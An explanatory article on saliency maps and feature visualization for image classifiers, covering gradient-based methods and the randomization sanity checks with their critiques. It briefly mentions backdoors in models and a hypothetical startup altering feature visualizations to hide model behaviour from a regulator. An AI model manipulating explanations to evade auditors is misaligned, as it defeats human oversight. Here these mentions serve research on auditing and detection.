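# Saliency maps and feature visualization after the tests of their reliability

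## Saliency maps, feature visualizations and what was expected of them in 2021

Saliency maps and feature visualizations are pictures that researchers make to see how a neural network for images arrives at its answers. A saliency map, also known as a feature attribution, is made for one photograph and one answer. It is the same size as the photograph and scores how much each pixel or region mattered to that answer. A feature visualization is a synthetic image that strongly activates one component of the network, and it is meant to indicate what that component responds to in general.

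Around 2021, saliency maps and feature visualizations were leading ways to look inside image models, and some researchers hoped that engineers and outside auditors would use them to catch faults. Other researchers have tested that hope by randomizing networks' weights, asking people to predict what a model will do, planting faults for the methods to find, deliberately altering explanations, and proving mathematical limits of the methods.

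### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. CaffeNet, an early network that appears in many visualization papers, takes pictures of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers. The network passes these numbers through a sequence of layers. In a convolutional layer, each filter, a small grid of weights, slides across the picture. At each position the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights and adds up the products, so a high total means that the patch closely matches the filter's pattern. A simple function called ReLU then replaces negative totals with zero. Each filter produces a map of numbers called a channel, and the next layer runs its own filters over these maps.

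The last layer produces one number per class, the class score or logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Most of the networks in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, to choose among 1,000 classes. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the correct class tends to get the highest score. Engineers don't write the weights by hand, so there is no design document that lists what each filter is for.

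Here, a unit means one neuron or one channel of a convolutional layer. A neuron's activation is a number, and a channel's is a map of numbers.

Nearly all the methods below rest on the gradient. If one pixel is brightened very slightly, the change in a class score divided by the change in the pixel is the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all pixels. Backpropagation, an algorithm that works backward from the output through the layers, computes the whole list in one pass. Engineers use the same algorithm during training to work out how to change the weights. To explain a network, they keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels.

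### The main saliency methods

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the common methods in one notation. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, the model $S$ turns it into class scores, and an explanation $E$ is a map with one value for each number in the input. Below, $S$ stands for only the score of the class under study.

The simplest method displays the gradient itself:

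$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

For a linear model $S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, which describes the model completely. For a deep network, the gradient describes the model only in a small neighborhood of the picture. Saturation is another limitation. When the evidence for a class is so strong that more of it no longer raises the score, the gradient drops toward zero at the pixels that produced the answer.

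Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel's own value, $x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$. In the linear case this gives $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$, the two inputs' contributions to the score. Adebayo and colleagues note that the product can ease saturation and make maps less diffuse, although it is still zero wherever the gradient is exactly zero. As a side effect, a pixel of value zero gets a score of zero whatever the network computes, so the outline of the picture tends to appear in the map.

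Integrated Gradients attacks saturation more directly. It takes a baseline picture $\bar{x}$ that stands for the absence of any feature, often a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight path from the baseline to the real picture. At entry $j$ of the input the map has the value

$$E_{\text{IG},j} = (x_j - \bar{x}_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_j}\Big|_{(1-t)\,\bar{x} \,+\, t\,x}\, dt$$

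An example with a single pixel shows the difference. Suppose the score equals the pixel's value $x$, capped at 1, and the pixel has the value 2. The gradient there is zero, so gradient times input is zero too. For Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so the method returns $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which is the whole score. In general, its entries sum to the picture's score minus the baseline's score.

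SmoothGrad is a wrapper for any of these maps. It adds random noise $g_i$ to the picture $N$ times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages them, which removes much of the speckle:

$$E_{\text{sg}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(x + g_i)$$

Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass by setting the negative entries of the gradient to zero at each ReLU, so that only positive entries are passed back toward the pixels. The resulting maps look crisp, but they no longer show the true gradient of the score.

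Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, where the channels are few pixels wide and respond to large parts of the picture. Write $A^k$ for the map of channel $k$ and $Z$ for the number of positions in it. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each channel, uses the averages as weights and keeps the positive part of the weighted sum:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

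The Grad-CAM map, enlarged to the size of the picture, shows a soft blob over a region. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this enlarged map pixel by pixel with the Guided Backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

Some methods in the same family don't use gradients. LIME hides parts of the picture, records the classifier's outputs and fits a simple model to them. SHAP approximates the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it. Some of the methods overlap. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that two others, ε-LRP and one version of DeepLift, are equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks without bias terms when the baseline is zero.

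The way a map is displayed also matters. Some researchers show absolute values, so a bright pixel means a large influence. Others keep the sign and use two colors for evidence for and against the class. Two maps that look alike in absolute values can differ once the signs are shown.

### How to make a feature visualization

Neuroscientists have long looked for the preferred stimulus of a brain cell. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while they recorded from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, present the artificial version as the same search. It has the advantage that the experimenter can compute the stimulus instead of guessing it. If $a(x)$ is the activation of a unit for the picture $x$, the task is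 to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x)$$

The name for this search is activation maximization, and Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced it in 2009. No formula gives the answer for a deep network, so the usual approach is gradient ascent. It starts from random noise and repeatedly moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, with step size $\epsilon$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

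The experimenter has to decide what to maximize. In *Feature Visualization*, the article that set the standard method, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) mostly used the activation of a whole channel. Other options are a single neuron at one position or an entire layer, which produces the hallucinatory pictures known as DeepDream. For output classes, they preferred the logit to the softmax probability, since the easiest way to raise a probability is often to suppress the other classes. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that a picture that maximizes the raw activation for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well, in which case it does not show what is specific to the hartebeest unit.

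In practice, plain gradient ascent produces images that people cannot interpret. When researchers used it to maximize CaffeNet's "bell pepper" output, they got a picture that the network classified as a bell pepper but that looks like noise to a person. Such images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that make a network give a wrong label. Olah and colleagues did not claim to fully understand why the noise appears, but they traced part of it to layers that shrink their maps by skipping positions or pooling neighbors, because these layers leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Most possible pictures look like nothing in the world, and nothing keeps an unconstrained search within the small fraction that people can interpret.

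These constraints are called regularization. One family discourages fine detail by subtracting a term $R(x)$ from the activation, for instance the total difference between neighboring pixels, or by blurring the picture a little at every step. This suppresses noise but also real edges. Another family transforms the picture at random before each step, which favors patterns that still produce a high activation after a slight shift over those that depend on exact pixel alignment. A third family uses a learned model of natural pictures. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator network that turns a short code into a realistic image. The search then runs over codes, so every candidate looks something like a photograph. The results are the most lifelike but also the hardest to interpret, because it is hard to tell whether a detail comes from the network under study or from the generator.

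The recipe of Olah and colleagues combines random transformations with a different way to store the picture, the Fourier parameterization. Any image is a sum of waves, from slow changes of brightness across the frame to flicker between adjacent pixels. Instead of pixel values, the optimizer adjusts the strengths of these waves, on a scale that gives all frequencies equal energy, so that the search moves slowly in the directions that add fine flicker. The recipe also removes the correlation between color channels, which the researchers measured on the training images. One round goes as follows:

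1. Take the current picture, which at the start is random noise, and pad it by 16 pixels.
2. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels, scale it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop the padding.
3. Run it through the network and read the activation of the chosen unit.
4. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the wave strengths and take one step uphill. (The authors used Adam, a standard optimizer, with a learning rate of 0.05.)

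They repeated this 2,560 times per image. The Fourier parameterization changes the path of the optimization but not the location of the maxima. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also steers it toward certain maxima, though it still seemed to reduce the noise when every other regularizer was switched off.

They applied the method to GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier also known as Inception-V1, and published a picture for every channel. Google Research's post *Feature Visualization* (2017), which announced the article, describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

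### Natural examples

A much simpler way to learn about a unit is to run a large set of real photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. These are its natural examples, and researchers commonly show the top nine.

Nguyen and colleagues list three weaknesses of interpreting a unit through the photographs that activate it most. The most revealing photograph may not be in the collection. The top nine may all show one type of picture when the unit responds to several. And a photograph does not show which of its contents drives the unit. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, it might be detecting the bird or the branch. Olah and colleagues made this last point their main argument for synthesizing images instead. They wrote that optimization separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies it, because adding a branch to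 the image does not raise the activation of a unit that responds only to birds.

That argument is strongest when regularization is weak, but weak regularization produces noisy images. Olah and colleagues recognized this trade-off and placed the methods on a spectrum from unconstrained optimization to natural examples. The closer a method's images are to real photographs, the more they reintroduce features that only happen to occur alongside what the unit detects.

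They also conceded that natural examples have an advantage, because these can show many kinds of picture and many levels of activation, whereas optimization tends to return a single extreme. For example, the visualization of one GoogLeNet channel showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers added a term that pushed several visualizations to differ from one another, some had no eyes, which pointed to fur texture instead. This correction was supported by natural examples, which included a spoon similar to dog fur in color and texture. Another channel responded to cats, foxes and cars. A single picture, whether natural or optimized, is misleading for a unit of this kind, and the researchers took such units as a sign that single neurons may be the wrong thing to look at.

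### What researchers hoped for

In 2017 Olah and colleagues called feature visualization "one of the most promising and developed research directions" for making networks interpretable. They also wrote that it would never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself, and they saw it as one building block among several. Four months later Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) combined it with other methods in an interface that showed a detected floppy ear together with its effect on the probability of "labrador retriever". At the same time Google released Lucid, the software that generated the visualizations, and anyone could use it in a web notebook without setup.

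By 2019 researchers also hoped to use feature visualization for debugging. Nguyen and colleagues described a classifier with a bug that swaps the color channels of every picture before the network receives it. Accuracy figures and saliency maps might not reveal the bug, but the visualizations come out in the swapped colors. In another case they synthesized pictures that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and the pictures showed branches with no birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph, the network's caption still mentioned one. The second case is better evidence, because an independent check confirmed a fault that the visualization had suggested, whereas in the first they had put the bug there themselves and knew what to look for. The opportunities listed at the end of their survey include building activation maximization into the testbeds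 for AI applications and finding rigorous ways to evaluate the method, which the field did not yet have.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) cites that proposal and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) as calls to use feature visualization in model audits. The 2020 report covers how developers could support claims about their systems with evidence. Its section on interpretability discusses interpretability methods in general, and the only technique it singles out as well developed is attribution for image classifiers (saliency maps). Brundage and colleagues expected interpretability to become a key component of audits in sensitive domains, and expected regulators or others to allow some applications only if auditors could adequately understand the model's behavior.

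Their two conditions were that an explanation should give its user enough insight into how the model makes predictions, and that it should be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes. They noted that faithfulness is hard to check because a researcher who already knew how the model behaves would not need the explanation. They also warned that misleading explanations could create unjustified trust.

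*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) made a broader call for inspecting models. The monitoring section, one of four in its roadmap, asks for ways to discover what a model can do before it does it. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted better detectors for backdoors, which are trigger patterns planted in training that make a model misbehave on cue. For example, a backdoored face-recognition system might open the door to anyone wearing a certain piece of jewelry. They also wanted tools to inspect models and foresee sudden jumps in capability, and suggested trying to predict a model's capabilities from its weights alone. To test whether detection methods are sensitive enough, they proposed that researchers hide known functions in models and try to find them. The roadmap does not name saliency maps or feature visualization as a tool for any of these tasks.

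Doubts had also been published by 2021. Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that the maps produced by Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly change when random numbers replace a network's weights. In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos granted that visualizations help build intuition but listed unproven assumptions that visualizations encourage: that the picture is representative of the neuron's behavior, that the neuron has a clearly bounded function, and that its behavior is representative of the network's.

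### Questions that a test can ask

"Is this method reliable?" can mean several things, and a method may do well on one reading and badly on another.

An explanation of a model should depend on the model. An edge detector traces the outlines in a photograph without using a model, yet Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps. The fact that a map looks right is therefore no evidence that it depends on the model. To test for dependence, a researcher changes the model and checks whether the explanation changes too. This test is easy to pass, since even a printout of every weight in the network would pass it.

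Only an experiment with people can show whether an explanation helps them predict what the model or unit will do, and the result means little without a comparison group that sees natural examples or no explanation. Whether an explanation helps is partly independent of whether it is faithful. A faithful map can be too intricate to use, and viewers may guess better with an unfaithful map if it draws their attention to the object in the photograph.

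To test whether a saliency map or feature visualization reveals a fault, a researcher needs a model whose fault is known in advance. The practical way to get one is to plant the fault, as Hendrycks and colleagues proposed for detection methods generally. The fault may be a backdoor or reliance on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the object.

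An auditor who receives a finished model from a company with something to hide needs to know whether the company could have altered the explanation without changing the model's behavior. Geirhos and colleagues describe a startup that wants to hide part of its model's behavior from a regulator who relies on feature visualizations. A developer who inspects her own model has no such opponent, so a method that is easy to manipulate may serve her well enough.

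## Randomizing a classifier's weights to see whether its saliency maps change

Adebayo and colleagues based their 2018 tests on the requirement that an explanation should change when the model does. If a saliency map looks the same after random numbers have replaced the trained weights, it carried no information about those weights, so an engineer cannot use it to find mistakes in them.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also describes the tests more generally in terms of invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave a method's output unchanged. Every method has some invariances, and they matter only when they conflict with the task. The tests can therefore rule out a method for a particular purpose, but they can't certify that a method is suitable. They also don't show whether a map that passes helps anyone find a fault, which Adebayo examined in later experiments with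 planted faults.

### How the test works

In the cascading version of the weight-randomization test, the researchers give the last layer, which computes the class scores, new random weights and draw the map again. Then they randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left. Even the first step should change the map, because the last layer determines which class gets the high score. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomize one layer at a time and keep all the others as trained, which isolates the layers that a map depends on.

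The largest network in the experiments was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that has the correct class among its top five guesses for 93.9% of test pictures. Adebayo and colleagues divided it into 17 blocks and randomized all the trainable parameters in each block. They also trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, which has small gray pictures of clothing in the same format. One was a network with two convolutional layers (99.2% test accuracy on the digits). The other was a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit is connected to every unit of the layer before (98.7% on the digits). The new weights came from a normal distribution with the extreme values cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

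To compare two maps, the researchers scaled both to the range from −1 to 1 and used four measures:

- Spearman's rank correlation of the absolute values. It is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.
- The same rank correlation with the signs left in, so that evidence for a class and evidence against it count as opposites.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares the two maps in small windows, here five pixels wide.
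- The correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the brightness changes in each 16-by-16-pixel cell of a map.

They computed SSIM and HOG only for ImageNet, since both measures suit natural images. To see what a low score looks like, they compared real maps for 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise, and every average score was within 0.005 of zero. The highest score for two maps of pure noise was 0.078, on the HOG measure. These scores give a baseline for each measure, but two maps of the same photograph may score above it simply because they share the photograph.

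### Which maps changed

Randomizing the weights changed both the plain gradient map and the Grad-CAM map, and Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. For Grad-CAM this depends on the measure, because its SSIM on Inception v3 stayed high, close to that of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues mention this only in a caption. The SSIM may have stayed high because Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs, and two smooth maps can agree in most five-pixel windows even if their blobs are in different places.

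Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed this test. Adebayo and colleagues report no change in these maps on any network or dataset, however many layers they randomized, and almost none when they randomized one layer at a time. In one of their examples, a network trained to predict children's age in months from X-rays of their bones produces a Guided Backpropagation map virtually indistinguishable from that of the same network with completely random weights.

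Part of this result came from a programming error. In a public review of Adebayo and colleagues' conference submission, a reviewer noted that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation maps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, so it must be zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero, but one corner was zero in the Grad-CAM map and not in the Guided Grad-CAM map. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed a bug in the code that had kept both kinds of map identical as the randomization reached the early layers.

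Sixt and colleagues replicated the main finding about Guided Backpropagation. They reran the cascade with different software on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two standard ImageNet classifiers, and the map still stayed the same when they randomized the last layer. The finding about Guided Grad-CAM is less certain, because a correct version of its map should change at least where the Grad-CAM map changes, and Sixt and colleagues did not retest it. The claim that nothing changes down to the lowest layer also deserves less weight, and the bone-age comparison probably does too.

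Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The outline of a junco, a small bird, was still visible in their maps after the researchers had randomized several blocks of Inception v3, and the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG scores also reflected the resemblance. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, a change that a person looking at the maps could easily have missed. On this measure, the curves for both methods coincide with the curve for the plain gradient, which passes the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the cascade for Integrated Gradients on an Inception network, and the rank correlation again dropped close to zero once the last layer was random.

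### Networks trained on shuffled labels

For the label-randomization test, Adebayo and colleagues compared two networks that had both learned something, whereas a network with random weights has learned nothing. They trained one on the true labels and another, with the same architecture, on labels shuffled among the training images. They trained the second network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of its training images. It could do this only by memorizing which image carried which label, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then computed saliency maps of the same test images for both networks.

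Suppose someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, trains a network on them, and gets the same explanations as from a network trained on the correct diagnoses. Then the explanations do not depend on the relationship between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke into disconnected pieces. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but those for the network trained on random labels still gave positive relevance to most of the handwritten digit, which an unsuspecting viewer would find plausible. Many signs flipped in the Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input maps, but the shape of the digit remained. The researchers thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

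This test is harder to interpret than the one with random weights. Another reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' submission pointed out that the features that help a network classify a digit could also help it memorize the digit. If so, two similar maps could both be accurate. The reviewer still expected some difference between the maps, and asked for more results on ImageNet because the digit images are unusual in that most of their pixels are exactly zero.

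### Multiplying by the input brings the picture back

These zeros explain much of what happens with gradient times input. Take a picture of four pixels, $x = (0, 0, 1, 1)$, and a linear model with the weights $(3, -2, 0.5, -4)$. The gradient map is the list of weights, and gradient times input is

$$(0, 0, 1, 1) \odot (3, -2, 0.5, -4) = (0, 0, 0.5, -4)$$

Now replace the weights with $(-1, 5, 2, 1)$:

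$$(0, 0, 1, 1) \odot (-1, 5, 2, 1) = (0, 0, 2, 1)$$

Every weight is different, but both products are zero wherever the input is zero. A viewer who sees the absolute values of the products sees two dark pixels followed by two bright ones in both cases. The rank correlation between the absolute values of the two lists of weights is −0.74, because different entries are large in each list. Between the absolute values of the two products it is 0.78, because both lists were multiplied by the same input.

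Keeping the signs of the values removes the resemblance on average. If random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, a list of weights is as probable as the same list with every sign flipped. Flipping the signs reverses the order of the pixels in the product, which turns a rank correlation of 0.3 into −0.3. The signed correlation therefore averages zero, no matter how much of the picture is black. Taking absolute values removes this cancellation.

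A photograph has few pixels that are exactly zero, so it's not obvious that the effect carries over. To test this, Adebayo and colleagues left out the network, multiplied each of several ImageNet photographs by two different random vectors and compared the products. They report that the photograph dominated the product even when the random vectors changed drastically. They concluded that methods of this family could be returning mostly the input whenever the gradient looks like noise, as it often does. The reviewer who raised the point about the zeros saw a more basic problem. Zero means no pen stroke in MNIST but black in a photograph, and it is hard to say why black pixels should get no relevance when gray or white ones do.

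Integrated Gradients inherits the effect because it also multiplies by the input, or more precisely by the difference between the input and the baseline. For a linear model the gradient is $w$ at every point along the path, so the standard result is

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot w$$

Adebayo and colleagues print $w/2$ instead of $w$ because their integral contains an extra factor for the position along the path. The four-pixel example shows that $w$ is correct. With a black baseline and the first set of weights, the entries $(0, 0, 0.5, -4)$ sum to −3.5, which equals the model's score for the picture minus its score for the baseline, as the method requires. Halving the entries would break this equality. The error does not affect the argument, since halving every entry changes neither the order of the pixels nor the look of the map. If the weights of a linear model are random,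 the gradient map is white noise, and the Integrated Gradients map is a noisy copy of the photograph.

### Where the edges come from

Gradient maps have no such multiplication, yet they too can trace outlines when the weights are random. To explain why, Adebayo and colleagues analyzed about the smallest convolutional network possible. It slides one 3-by-3 filter $w$ over a gray picture, applies ReLU and adds up the results to get a single output $l$. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's total is positive, so that ReLU lets it through, and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is

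$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i-k,\,j-m}\, w_{km}$$

In this formula, the gradient depends only on which of the nine filter positions around the pixel are on. The pixel's brightness does not appear. In a uniform region, all nine are on or all are off, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, only some are on, so the gradient is different.

A single row of pixels shows this. Let the brightness be $(1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3)$ and let the filter have the weights $(1, -2, 0.5)$. The total is −0.5 where the filter covers three 1s and −1.5 where it covers three 3s, and ReLU sets both to zero. At the fourth pixel the filter covers 1, 1 and 3, so the total is $1 - 2 + 1.5 = 0.5$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. At the fifth pixel the total is −3.5, which becomes zero. Only the fourth position has a nonzero output, so the gradient map of the row is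 $(0, 0, 1, -2, 0.5, 0, 0, 0)$. The map marks the step in brightness, although nobody designed the filter to find steps.

For deeper networks, Adebayo and colleagues say only that "perhaps a similar principle applies". One reviewer called the analysis hand-wavy and pointed out that the maps also include many parts of the pictures that aren't edges. Another noted that a single convolutional layer with pooling is a kind of edge detector, so edges in its map may not be a failure of the explanation. In this network, the map is the exact derivative of the output. The example is better evidence about architecture, because it shows that convolution and ReLU can produce outlines before any training. Adebayo and colleagues accept that such a map may carry some information about the architecture, but would use it only for tasks where the architecture is all one needs to know.

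The researchers also compared the saliency maps from Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector, using photographs of a junco, an ear of corn and a terrier. The maps most similar to the edge detector's output came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which were also the least sensitive to randomization. They then blanked out everything in a photograph except its edges and recomputed the maps. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM looked much as they had before. Edges usually outline the object that the network names, so a viewer who expects an explanation will readily see one in them. The resemblance alone proves little, because networks do use edges and shapes, as a reviewer also observed. It becomes a problem when the maps also change little after the network's weights are randomized.

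### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the photograph

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) gave a mathematical account of Guided Backpropagation. They had noticed that its maps for a trained VGG-16 hardly depend on the class. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the maps for "tabby" and for a randomly chosen class look almost the same, whereas the plain gradient maps for the two classes differ greatly.

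Their basic model is a network with one convolutional layer of $N$ filters, followed by ReLU and a layer that computes the class scores, with all weights drawn from a normal distribution around zero. Consider one small patch $y$ of the picture. Let $w_i$ be the weights of filter $i$, and let $v_i$ be the weight that connects the filter's output at this patch to the class score. Up to scale, the patch contributes to the map

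$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(v_i)\, w_i\, \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot y > 0]$$

The last factor is 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 otherwise. For the plain gradient, $h(v) = v$. For Guided Backpropagation, $h(v) = \max(v, 0)$, because the method discards negative gradients at the ReLU.

With many filters, the average is close to the product of two separate averages, one of $h(v_i)$ and one of the filters that respond. The filters that respond all have a positive match with $y$. Their components at right angles to $y$ point in all directions and cancel, so their average points along $y$ and looks like the patch. In Guided Backpropagation the average of $h(v_i)$ is positive, so the product also looks like the patch, and all the patches together approximately rebuild the photograph. In the plain gradient the average of $v_i$ is zero, so only random fluctuation remains.

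Only the $v_i$ depend on the class, and the average of their positive parts is about the same for every class, so the map does not depend on the class.

Larger patches need more filters for a good reconstruction. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colors are enough to keep the error below 0.1. Each unit in a fully connected layer covers the whole picture, so the theory predicts a poor reconstruction there. This matched the experiments, in which Guided Backpropagation reconstructed the cat with random convolutional networks but produced noise with a random fully connected network of 4,096 hidden units. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller picture, the fully connected network gave a worse result than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

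DeconvNet, an older method, discards negative gradients during the backward pass but does not take into account which filters responded, so it produces noise in the basic model. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling, a layer that passes on only the largest value in each small window, DeconvNet's map showed the cat too, because max-pooling mostly selects filters that responded.

The theory is weaker for trained networks because their weights are not random. Nie and colleagues argue that trained filters cover only certain patterns, so patches that match none of them disappear, leaving a partial reconstruction without much of the background. To explain why the map still doesn't depend on the class, they observe that the weights into different units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer have nearly the same distribution. This explanation is only a heuristic, since two units can have the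 same distribution of weights and still respond to different things.

Their measurements support the conclusion better than this argument does. They computed the distance between the maps for two randomly chosen classes across 10,000 ImageNet pictures. The distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for Guided Backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both trained and random networks. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labeled it a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed markedly, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed nearly the same.

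In a further experiment they stopped the cascade partway, keeping the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and randomizing the rest. Randomizing the fully connected layers at the top barely changed the Guided Backpropagation map. But as fewer convolutional layers kept their trained weights, more of the background reappeared, and randomizing only the first layer made the map blurry. This agrees with the correction by Sixt and colleagues. Guided Backpropagation does depend on the early layers, which filter the picture, but hardly at all on the later ones, which determine the class.

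### Other methods with altered backward passes

Sixt and colleagues found the same weakness in several methods that Adebayo and colleagues had not reported as failing. One is a common variant of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the class score and passes it down through the network, with each unit dividing its share among the units that contributed to it. This variant counts only positive contributions, so each layer acts as a matrix with no negative entries.

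Multiplying more such tables together makes the result depend less on where the relevance started. Suppose that each layer has two units, and that each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other. If all the relevance starts at the left unit, the shares after one, two and three layers are (0.6, 0.4), (0.52, 0.48) and (0.504, 0.496). If it all starts at the right unit, the shares are reversed. After three layers the two cases are nearly the same, so the map can hardly depend on which class the relevance came from. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix that sends every starting vector in the same direction.

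Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect on 200 ImageNet pictures. For the methods that converge, the maps for the correct class and a random class had an SSIM very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other methods. In one photograph of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, the LRP maps for "cat" and "dog" were almost identical. Of the methods that alter the backward pass, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem. Its rules let positive and negative relevance mix, and when they removed the mixing, it converged like the rest. They suspect that few people had noticed the problem because the usual datasets show one object per picture, so nobody had reason to compute a map for a second class.

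*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) combined the two explanations. It showed that Guided Backpropagation, this variant of LRP and two related methods all remove terms that point away from the layer's input. In a random network with one hidden layer, any method that does this approximately returns the picture if there are enough filters. The proof assumes only that the weights favor no direction, which includes the normal distribution assumed by Nie and colleagues as a special case.

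### The test as a routine check

Researchers have also applied the randomization tests to other kinds of model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate several objects in a picture. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the cascade on a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomization, and concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The test does not justify that conclusion, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong about what the model uses. A failure can also be ambiguous, because the result can depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed when the task was changed.

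## The dispute over what the randomization test shows

Critics of the weight-randomization test mostly accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they dispute what researchers infer from the scores. A method that uses the weights can still produce a similar map after the weights are randomized, and a map that changes a lot isn't necessarily a good explanation. Several of the critics had helped invent methods that did badly on the test, so their arguments need checking, but most of the arguments can be checked with simple arithmetic.

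### Absolute values and black pixels

In an early workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported that Integrated Gradients maps hardly change when random weights replace the trained ones. The first reply, *A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), came from two of the researchers who had introduced the method. They attributed the result to the comparison's use of absolute values and its inclusion of pixels that Integrated Gradients scores as zero for every network.

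The second choice matters on MNIST because nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, and with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero. Suppose that a fraction $z$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and that the remaining pixels have positive scores in unrelated orders. The shared zeros tie for the lowest rank in both maps, which pushes the rank correlation up to about

$$\frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}$$

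If half the picture is black, the expected correlation is 0.86, and if 80% is black, it is 0.98. Sundararajan and Taly simulated two random lists that shared zeros in half their entries and similarly found a correlation above 0.8. Two maps that have nothing in common except the picture should therefore score near 1.

They then left out the black pixels and repeated the cascade on 50 digits. The correlation dropped sharply as soon as the output layer was random, but it leveled off at about 0.4. The remaining correlation again comes from multiplying by the input, which tends to give bright pixels large absolute scores in any network. Pairs of maps made from the same digit but unrelated random gradients had an average correlation of 0.424. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

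Integrated Gradients therefore passes the test when the values keep their signs, as it did in the full paper that Adebayo and colleagues published later in 2018. But an engineer who displays absolute values still sees the digit after randomization. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers. They wrote that they had shown only that this evidence against the methods did not hold, not that the methods were trustworthy.

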